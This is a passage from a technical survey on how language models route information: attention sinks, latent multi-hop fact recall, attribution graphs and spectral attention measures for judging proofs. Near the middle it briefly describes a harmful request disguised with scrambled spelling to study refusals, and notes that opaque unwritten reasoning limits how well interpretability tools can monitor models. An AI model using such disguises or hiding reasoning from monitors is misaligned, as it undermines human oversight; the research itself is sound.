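Like language models, graph Transformers mix information globally, but they have no first token. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (October 2026), Bismuth studied GRIT, a graph Transformer that scores pairs of nodes with a gated sum instead of a dot product. On molecules with about 23 atoms, only 9% of GRIT's heads shared a sink, compared with 95 to 100% in small language models on texts of the same length. When Bismuth replaced only the scoring formula with a dot product, GRIT's figure rose to 68%.

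A dot product grows with the length of the key, so a node with a long vector can become a sink, attracting almost all the attention, whereas GRIT's score levels off. Doubling the length of one node's vector made it a sink in at most 0.2% of GRIT's heads, but in up to 39% of heads with dot-product scoring. Switching to the dot product also made the model much less accurate, so Bismuth compared two versions with the same accuracy, neither of which received the molecule's bonds. The figures were then 21% for GRIT's gated score and 53% for the dot product.

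So sinks depend on the scoring formula, and global attention alone doesn't produce them. GRIT also formed fewer sinks when trained on larger graphs, whereas language models form more sinks with longer texts. These results don't refute the idea that sinks act as a brake on over-smoothing, because Bismuth's ten-layer models showed little over-smoothing to prevent. Testing that idea would require graph Transformers deep enough for their nodes to become alike.

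### Failures known before the theory

The brake hypothesis led to successful predictions about when sinks grow stronger, but the sinks themselves were already known. The U-shaped curve, in which language models retrieve information better from the start or end of a long text than from the middle, was also already known. The route counts explain the advantage of the start. To explain the advantage of the end, Barbero and colleagues add that models learn to favour recent tokens, which isn't part of the bound. Lee and Clark suggest instead that tokens in the middle lose their own content because so many routes pass through them. Their modified model removed the dip in the middle, which fits their explanation but would also fit others, since the modification reduces attention to early tokens most.

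Lee applies the theory to pause tokens, blank tokens that some designers add to a prompt and whose vectors the model learns in training. Their inventors described them as giving the model extra time to think, and found that they worked better at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. Lee attributes this to the runway. Blank tokens at the end give the prompt's last words more routes to the position that predicts the next word, while those at the start can only serve as sinks. Lee therefore proposes adding them at both ends, which would make the explanation testable because the tokens at the start should mainly reduce over-smoothing and those at the end over-squashing.

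## Multi-step reasoning inside large language models

Many questions depend on facts that are not in the prompt. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model needs two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The problem graph has three nodes, Dallas, Texas and Austin, but only Dallas appears in the prompt, and the facts linking the nodes have to come from the model's parameters.

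Because of the causal mask, tokens before "Dallas" can't receive anything from it, so the model can derive the middle answer, "Texas", only at "Dallas" or at the final "is". An MLP could add "Texas" to the vector at "Dallas", and an attention head could then move it to "is". Alternatively, a head could copy "Dallas" to "is", where an MLP turns it into "Texas". Both routes put an edge from "Dallas" to "is" in the attention graph, though perhaps in different layers. A model that had memorised "Austin" as the usual continuation, and never formed "Texas", could have the same edge. So we can't tell from the attention graph alone whether the model took one step or two.

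### Unwritten recall in the models of 2024

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they checked whether the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder was stronger when the prompt's description of the singer referred to him than when it referred to someone else. For the second, they checked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder made the model use what it knew about his mother. They counted a prompt as evidence of two-step reasoning if it passed both tests. If each test came out at random, a quarter of the prompts would pass both.

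For certain types of relation, more than 80% did. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reason why the second step might fail. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the middle answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. The paper found that models work out the middle answer in early layers and begin the second step only in later layers, which may no longer contain the necessary fact.

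Suppose a model has 40 layers, and the MLPs that store who married whom are in layers 10 to 20. If "John Lennon" reaches the last token in layer 25, no later layer can supply "Yoko Ono". The model can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". The tree-climbing model didn't have this problem because its facts were in the prompt, where a head in any later layer could attend to them.

Both studies used facts that the models had learned from ordinary text, so a model might have seen the two facts together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by training Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with one learned from ordinary text without writing out their reasoning, which is good evidence of real two-step reasoning. They failed to combine two invented facts this way, but that result is harder to interpret,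 since a model may store a fact from brief additional training differently from one it has seen many times.

Later work also questioned whether the reasoning steps follow the order of the layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests this on questions with two to four hops. An inversion occurs when a later answer becomes readable in an earlier layer than the intermediate answer it should depend on. This would be impossible if the model needed the intermediate answer first, but it could happen if the model guesses the final answer from the words of the question while also working through the steps.

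### How many steps current models manage

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested newer models on chains of facts that no one is likely to have written down, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. The questions have enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

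| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The filler adds nodes to the token graph but no layers. The extra tokens may hold partial results, as the register tokens did in the tree-climbing model, but Greenblatt measured only accuracy.

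Repeating the question worked about as well. One reason may be the causal mask. In the first copy, the words "What element has atomic number" come before the part about Tesla and can't receive information from it, but in the second copy every token can attend to the complete first copy.

Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts needed for each hop. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Following a chain through the prompt was therefore much easier than retrieving each link from the parameters. Models also did better when they only had to add up several independent facts, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Recalling several facts at once is apparently hard even when none depends on another.

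By September 2026, the limit had moved. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 questions, again without written reasoning. Four of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and each version identifies the city less directly than the last:

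| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

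GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs layers more than once. Subramani suspects that this helps because a second pass through the early layers gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored there. That would solve the problem Biran and colleagues described, in which the model finds the middle answer only after passing the layers that could use it. Subramani's only evidence is the difference in accuracy between the two models, which may differ in many other ways. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model and not to the loops.

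Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step computation an architecture permits without written text. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 in this respect. The number of available steps has therefore grown much less than the length of the reasoning chains, so earlier models must have had layers they couldn't use for multi-step reasoning.

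Chaining facts is only one kind of reasoning that models do without writing it out. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person typically needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. Subramani puts this time at two to three minutes for earlier models and reports early indications of 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra.

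### From tokens to features

Accuracy can show that a model connects two facts, but not where in the model this happens. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace a single answer through a model's internal features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

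A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or the instruction to name a capital. Single neurons make poor features because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them most.

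The transcoder copies the MLPs imperfectly. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the copy differs from the original. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output.

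Fixing these values makes the rest of the calculation linear, so the input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, and a "state" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2. Their edges are 2 and 0.6, so "Texas" receives 2.6. If its threshold is 1, it becomes active at 2.6 and sends contributions of its own.

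The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which account for about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The researchers then manually group features with similar meanings.

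Attribution graphs and attention graphs describe the same forward pass differently:

| | Attention graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Token positions | Features at a given layer and position, with tokens, errors and outputs |
| Edge | Share of one head's attention, between 0 and 1 | Contribution to a feature or output, positive or negative |
| "Dallas" becomes "Texas" in an MLP | No edge | Edge between two features |
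| Separate heads | Separate edges | Added together |

An attention graph has an edge from each token to itself, but that edge is the same whether or not the MLP then turns "Dallas" into "Texas". An attribution graph can show several reasoning steps at one token. Lindsey and colleagues often found graphs with nodes in all layers at the last token but only in the lower layers at earlier tokens. The model seems to collect information from other tokens early and then do much of its computation at the last position, and a token-level graph shows little of that computation.

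### Testing the Texas step

As expected, in the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A correct answer to this question therefore doesn't prove that the model reasoned in two steps.

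An attribution graph describes the corrected copy, which could reach the same output by a different method from the original model. The researchers therefore tested the graph's predictions on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and those that come after them, but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

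In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the intermediate answer. They took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the answer depends on "Texas", whereas a linear probe could only have shown that "Texas" was present. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activation.

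In such tests, direct effects within the layers before a chosen point must match the graph's prediction, because the technique holds activity in those layers at the values the intervention sets. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. The Dallas result therefore shows that at least one commercial model has done two-step reasoning in a single forward pass, but not how often this happens.

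### Edges without an explanation

Because the method fixes the attention weights, an attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to the first token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. An induction head would explain this edge, since "Sally" followed the previous "Aunt", but the graph does not show that match.

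When a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the attribution graph traces its answer, "B", to the letter B beside 1945. The graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other two years. Ameisen and colleagues say that such gaps make the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

This omission, which rollout shares, matters most when the result of one lookup shapes the query for the next. Attribution graphs therefore work best when the model recalls facts from its parameters, as in the Dallas example, and are weakest when it looks up facts in the prompt, as the small models in earlier experiments did.

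### Explaining why a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap four months later. If we write the vectors of the receiving and sending tokens as sums of features, the attention score between them becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a\sum_b x_a\,y_b\,(W_Q f_a)\cdot(W_K g_b)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

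Here $x_a$ is the activity of feature *a* at the receiving token and $f_a$ is its vector. Likewise, $y_b$ and $g_b$ are the activity and vector of feature *b* at the sending token. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features to the score.

Kamath and colleagues used a prompt that mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", where the model has to supply "Sue". Suppose the last token has a "Mary" feature with activity 2 and an "aunt's name" feature with activity 1, while "Sue" has a "word after Mary" feature with activity 2 and an "aunt's name" feature with activity 1. If the two matching pairs have strengths of 0.5 and 1 and the mixed pairs have strength 0, the attention score for "Sue" is (2 × 2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1 × 1) = 3, and both matching pairs contribute to it. Kamath and colleagues found both interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with several weaker ones.

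To connect the scores to the graph, they also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. This is impractical if an edge can span many layers, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially. So they used features of the residual stream at every layer, which means each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

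With this method, they traced both rounds of the induction in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. First, heads at "Sally" look for a title in front of a name and copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Then heads at the second "Aunt" look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of about 3 to 10% of the heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". The two rounds are the same as in the small models, but the matching depends partly on what kind of word a token is.

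Cutting a single edge can be misleading. In this test, when one head stopped attending to "Sally", heads in later layers seemed to compensate. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns more than halved the number of heads that had to change for the same effect.

For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. They could change the model's choice by weakening this feature at one option and strengthening it at another. They then tried to trace how the model knows that 1945 is correct. They found features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but they couldn't see how the two were connected because of error terms.

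Their analysis of yes-or-no questions shows how much an attention pattern can contribute. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the stated one, as they had expected. Instead, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Each group copies a different signal, so the result of the comparison depends on which heads have strong edges. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The attention graph includes this information because it keeps the heads separate, while the original attribution graph does not.

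The method of Kamath and colleagues explains attention scores, not attention weights, so it can't directly account for a head that attends to "Sally" partly because all the other scores are low. It can list the negative contributions at other tokens, but someone has to search for the important ones by hand. A head can also have different functions in different texts. HeadVis, a tool Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, is meant to test whether a head's apparent role on a few prompts holds on a broad range of text.

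*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint space of queries and keys into a few directions that people can interpret. Attention scores are high when the features of a query and a key line up in these directions. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs with interpretable features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. Each graph has separate nodes for attention features and MLP features, so it contains both attention and MLP steps, and it shows the tokens these nodes draw on.

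### The retreat from complete maps

Even with attention included, the graphs cover only part of a model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later. Multi-step reasoning needs such long sequences of effects. In one test, the researchers disguised a harmful request with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show where the model's refusal came from.

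During the year before December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from fully explaining a model's mechanisms as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this has proven difficult and that the team now favours research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

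Part of Lindsey's argument is that models are doing more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so its text gives a less complete record of how it reached an answer. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into words. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

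The Jacobian lens, one such tool, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It uses averaged derivatives, the same kind of quantity that measures over-squashing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the internal vectors into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. For the Dallas prompt, a lens like this could locate "Texas" at a particular layer and token, which would recover the missing node of the problem graph but not the edges. Testing whether "Austin" depends on "Texas" would still take an intervention.

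## Whether the shape of an attention graph shows correct reasoning

Tracing a single answer through a model takes a lot of work and fails on many prompts, so several research groups have looked for a shortcut. If attention graphs had a recognisable shape whenever a model reasons correctly, software could check answers by measuring that shape, without anyone working out what each edge does. The main studies, all from 2026, used open models of at most about 14 billion parameters, because companies that sell access to larger models rarely let outsiders see the attention weights.

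The shape of an attention graph is easiest to check when we know what it should be, as we do when the prompt lists the edges of a graph.

### Recovering a graph from the prompt

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SLASH the Sink*, gave Llama and Qwen models lists of edges such as "(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)", with edges that start at the same node placed next to each other. For each list, they built a reference matrix that links two tokens if their edges start at the same node. In this example, it links the tokens of (0,1) to those of (0,3), but neither to those of (2,3). In some middle-layer heads, each token attended most to the start of the text and more weakly to earlier tokens whose edges had the same starting node. On an attention map, this weaker pattern forms a row of triangles, which they call a sawtooth. They conclude that the models rebuild the graph internally.

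The reference matrix supports only a narrower conclusion because it groups edges by starting node, whereas a path runs from the end of one edge to the start of another. "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" start at different nodes, so the matrix doesn't link them. A head could match the matrix perfectly without connecting the two facts that two-step reasoning has to combine. Each group is also an unbroken stretch of text, so a head that attends to whatever came just before would also produce something like a sawtooth.

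The start of the text acts as an attention sink in these heads and dilutes the pattern. Suppose it takes 0.8 of every token's attention. All tokens then receive mostly the same message, and the differences between their messages shrink to a fifth of what they would be without the sink. To counter this, Liu and colleagues multiply the sink's weight by a factor, say 0.5, and divide the freed weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. The sink's share falls to 0.4 and the other tokens' share rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which triples the differences between messages. This calculation leaves out the residual connection, which also keeps tokens distinct.

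They applied the remedy to every head in the layers that contained sawtooth heads, with a factor tuned for each model and task:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | With less sink | Qwen3-8B | With less sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding whether a graph has a cycle | 66.0% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Finding whether two nodes are connected | 73.0% | 79.7% | 53.7% | 85.8% |
| Shortest path | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
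| Average of nine tasks | 28.2% | 35.2% | 17.4% | 36.7% |

The remedy also worked when the edges came in mixed order, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles from 31.5% to 84.3%.

It's less clear that the gain comes from a recovered graph. If the sawtooth heads held the graph, reducing the sink in those heads alone should have helped, but in Qwen3-8B doing so lowered accuracy on cycles from 39.5% to 14.3%, while reducing the sink in every layer raised it to 81.0%. Some of the improvement may also come from how the models answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions about molecules, Qwen3-8B went from 0.3% to 48.5%. A score near zero suggests that the model wasn't giving a usable answer, so the remedy may have fixed the answer format. Accuracy on the shortest-path task, which depends most directly on following edges in sequence, hardly changed.

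### Neighbours that are far apart in the text

Writing a graph out as text can put neighbouring nodes far apart. If a node has ten neighbours, at least one of them is five or more places away from it in any list of the nodes. With 100 tokens of text per node, that is a gap of about 500 tokens. A GNN doesn't have this problem because it receives the edges directly.

Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, argue that rotary position encoding weakens attention across such gaps. This method rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Some parts of the vectors rotate quickly and others slowly. If the match between two tokens is spread evenly over all these parts, the fraction of the expected score that survives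 a gap of δ tokens is roughly

$$r(\delta)\approx 1-\frac{\ln\delta+0.577}{\ln b}$$

where *b* is a constant that sets the range of speeds. With *b* = 10,000, about 44% of the score survives a gap of 100 tokens and 19% a gap of 1,000. Each doubling of the gap costs another 7.5 percentage points. A trained model can avoid much of this loss by putting the match into the slowly rotating parts, so the formula describes a tendency that training may correct.

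To see whether the loss matters, they gave Qwen2.5-3B a task on pieces of real citation networks. The prompt lists nodes with their labels and neighbours, and the model must name the most common label among one node's neighbours. If node 0 has three neighbours, two labelled "Theory" and one "Neural Networks", the answer is "Theory". For each neighbour, they counted how many tokens received a higher attention score from the last token of the prompt. Neighbours ranked lower the farther away they were, and their rank fell faster with distance when the model answered wrongly. Even at similar distances, neighbours ranked lower when the model answered wrongly.

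Weak attention to the neighbours may cause the errors, or both may come from something else, such as a node with many labels to count. An intervention by Loveland and colleagues favours the first explanation. They added a bonus to the attention scores between tokens of nodes that are close in the graph. Accuracy on one network rose from 83.3% to 90.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3% to 87.9% for Ministral-3B. On ordinary node classification, the gains were at most five points. Because the bonus comes from the true graph, the experiment shows that models use the edges well when given them, but not how much of the graph they work out on their own.

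*Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (Vajda, 2026) builds the graph into a Llama model with one billion parameters. The modified model restarts the position count in every node, so the order of the nodes makes no difference, and learns attention bonuses that depend on how two nodes are related in the graph. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered 98.0% of questions that required following a four-hop path among 128 nodes of 512 tokens each, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary model with matching training. Distance explains only part of that gap, since the ordinary model still reached just 27.5% with 16 nodes of 64 tokens each.

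In a separate experiment, Vajda fine-tuned the modified model to predict whether two nodes belong to the same connected part of a graph. An attention map shows high weights within each part and almost no weight between parts, which Vajda interprets as heads learning to simulate message passing. The evidence is only this one map, and the bonuses could produce it without several rounds of messages. Some bonuses are calculated from the shortest path between two nodes or the chance that a random walk leads from one to the other. Nodes in separate parts have no path between them and a random-walk chance of zero, so these bonuses already encode whether two nodes are connected.

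### Measuring the shape

Most prompts don't state a graph to compare the attention graph with. In *Geometry of Reason*, Valentin Noël instead measures general properties of the attention graph's shape using spectral graph theory, which describes a graph through the eigenvalues of a matrix built from it.

Suppose a head computes these weights for four tokens, with one row per receiver:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8&0\\0.1&0.1&0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

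Tokens 1 and 2 form one close pair, and tokens 3 and 4 another. Noël first makes the weights symmetric by averaging the matrix with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The link between tokens 1 and 2 becomes (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 in both directions, as does the link between tokens 3 and 4. The four links between the pairs are 0.05 each. When there are several heads, Noël averages their matrices.

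The graph Laplacian is a matrix with the negative of each link's weight off the diagonal. Each diagonal entry is the sum of that token's links to other tokens:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&-0.2&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.2&0.3&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.05&-0.05&0.3&-0.2\\-0.05&-0.05&-0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of *L* is a pattern of numbers, one per token, that *L* only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. This matrix has four:

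| Pattern over tokens 1 to 4 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0.5 |

The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. If the links between the two pairs had weight 0, the Fiedler value would also be 0, because the graph would split into two disconnected pieces. If each of those links had weight 0.1, the Fiedler value would be 0.4.

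The high-frequency share also depends on the tokens' states. The larger a pattern's eigenvalue, the more the pattern changes between strongly linked tokens. If each state is a single number and the four states are 3, 3, 1 and 1, they equal twice the first pattern plus the second, so none of their energy (the sum of squares, here 20) lies in the upper half of the spectrum. If the same states are reordered to 3, 1, 3 and 1, closely linked tokens have different states. The states now equal twice the first pattern plus the third, and the third accounts for 4 of the 20, so the high-frequency share is 20%.

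### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël expected that valid proofs would give well-connected graphs with a small high-frequency share. The test used 454 proofs of problems from MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Noël ran each proof through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier then labeled the proof valid or invalid by comparing one measure from one layer with a threshold.

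The expected difference appeared in all seven models. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the high-frequency share averaged 0.17 for valid proofs and 0.33 for invalid ones. The accuracy of the classifier depends on how one chooses the threshold:

| Choice of threshold | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Best fit to all the proofs | 85.9% to 95.6% |
| Cross-validation, with measure, layer and threshold chosen on other proofs | 82.8% to 85.9% |
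| Single test on a fifth of the proofs | 73.6% to 83.5% |
| Always answering "invalid" | 57% |

The best-fit figures are too optimistic, because the same proofs determined the threshold and the score. The cross-validated ones give a fairer estimate.

The high-frequency share also helped to choose between proof attempts. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts per problem. Picking one at random gave a correct proof for 22.4% of the problems. Picking the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 29.8%, picking the one with the lowest high-frequency share gave 34.2%, and combining the two criteria gave 37.1%. On Phi-3.5-mini, picking by high-frequency share gave a correct proof for 37.8% of the problems, compared with 31.2% when picking by probability.

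### What separates the proofs

People wrote the 154 proofs that were valid from the start, and models wrote the 300 others. A classifier that recognised human style would therefore do well without measuring validity. The reranking test best answers this objection, because the model wrote all the attempts. But it covers only two models, and its gains of 4.4 and 6.6 points are much smaller than the classification results suggest.

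In one of two further controls, Noël compared 16 model-written proofs with 16 others that contained real errors. The first 16 were logically sound, but Lean had rejected them for technical reasons. Only the Fiedler value distinguished the groups reliably. *Geometry of Reason* uses the word "reclaimed" both for these 16 sound proofs and for rejected proofs that the spectral classifier had called valid. If the 16 came from the latter, the classifier had already selected them for looking valid.

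In the other control, Noël corrupted 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting the wrong lemma. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the high-frequency share rose clearly, from 0.331 to 0.378, and all the other measures changed too, so human authorship can't be the whole explanation. But this rise was only about 40% of the gap between valid and invalid proofs in the main data, which had shares of 0.332 and 0.450 in the same layer. Style or other differences may account for the rest. Deleting a step or using the wrong lemma also makes a text less predictable, and that may have caused the change instead of the faulty logic. Testing harmless edits, such as renaming a variable, would help separate the two explanations.

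Another problem is that Noël changed 33 to 51 labels per model to "valid", all for proofs that the spectral classifier had called valid and Lean had rejected. Noël often found these proofs sound. For example, Lean rejected a proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11 merely because it ran out of time. But an audit of 51 such proofs found that only 64.8% were logically sound and had failed for minor or technical reasons. In another 13.7%, the model that wrote the proof had admitted that it was incomplete. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changed labels make up 8.6% of the data, enough to account for much of the difference between an accuracy in the mid-80s and one in the mid-90s.

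The signal is also strong where there is little reasoning to detect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the measure that separated the proofs best was the Fiedler value in the very first layer, 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones. Attention weights in that layer depend only on which tokens the text contains and where they stand, because no earlier layer has combined anything. The difference there has to come from wording, format or length. (Within each of five length bands, the classifier was still right for more than 90% of the proofs, so length can't be the only cause.)

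The separation also shrinks as proofs get longer. Noël reports it as the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. It was 6.69 for proofs with a single command, 1.31 for proofs with seven or more commands, and 0.78 for ordinary written solutions to mathematics problems. If the measure detected correct chains of reasoning, one would expect it to work at least as well on proofs that contain a chain as on single-command proofs.

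Making the weights symmetric also removes the direction of each edge, so graphs that allow different computations can have the same Fiedler value. In one graph of three tokens, token 2 attends to token 1 and token 3 attends to token 2, so a result can pass along the chain. In another, token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2 separately. If every weight is 0.5, both graphs become a line of three tokens with two links of 0.25, and both have a Fiedler value of 0.25. But the first could carry out two dependent steps, and the second only two independent lookups. The Fiedler value of the second graph includes a route from token 1 to token 2 through token 3, which the causal mask blocks.

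### The same measures on sequences of numbers

In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied closely related measures to sequences of three-digit numbers. Their experiment suggests what the measures respond to, though it doesn't replicate the proof experiment. They gave Llama-3.2-3B constant sequences, sequences that repeated after 2 to 64 numbers, and chaotic sequences, which follow a fixed rule but never settle into a repeating pattern.

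In long prompts, the more regular sequences gave better-connected attention graphs and a lower high-frequency share, which is the pattern Noël associates with valid proofs. The sequence that repeats after 64 numbers begins its first repetition after 128 tokens, because a comma follows each number. Up to about that point, its graph contained a tight cluster like those of the chaotic sequences, but no similar clusters formed later. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the differences between sequences, so the measures depend on the order of the tokens as well as on which tokens appear.

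A chaotic sequence can still be valid, and the measures differed even between sequences that the model continued about equally well. The proof results might therefore arise because human proofs look more regular to a model than other models' failed attempts do. Bao and colleagues don't test this explanation on proofs. They found that the measures change with prompt length and that ordinary language and code look less regular than numbers, so comparisons need closely matched texts. They propose using versions of the measures that keep the direction of edges, which could distinguish a chain from two separate lookups.

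### Right and wrong answers from retrieved text

Attribution graphs, which trace contributions between a model's features, keep the direction of edges and include the MLPs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the shapes of these graphs for right and wrong answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Models often answer wrongly even when the passages contain the information they need.

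The researchers used three sets of questions that require combining several passages. Llama-3 8B answered them, and another language model judged the answers. For each set, the researchers took 500 right and 500 wrong answers, built an attribution graph for each, and merged the features at each token so that edges run between tokens. The right answers differed in several ways:

- The longest chain of edges was longer.
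- Tokens had more connections on average, and fewer groups of three tokens had no edge between them.
- The most central token was less dominant. They measured this with PageRank, which gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it.
- More of the active features were in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, and fewer in the earliest ones.

Qwen3-8B gave similar results. The longer chains fit the idea that right answers need several dependent steps, so they are better evidence about reasoning than an undirected measure could give. But a long chain can also lead to a wrong answer. And if the questions the model gets right are easier, some of the differences in shape could come from the questions rather than from how the model handled them.

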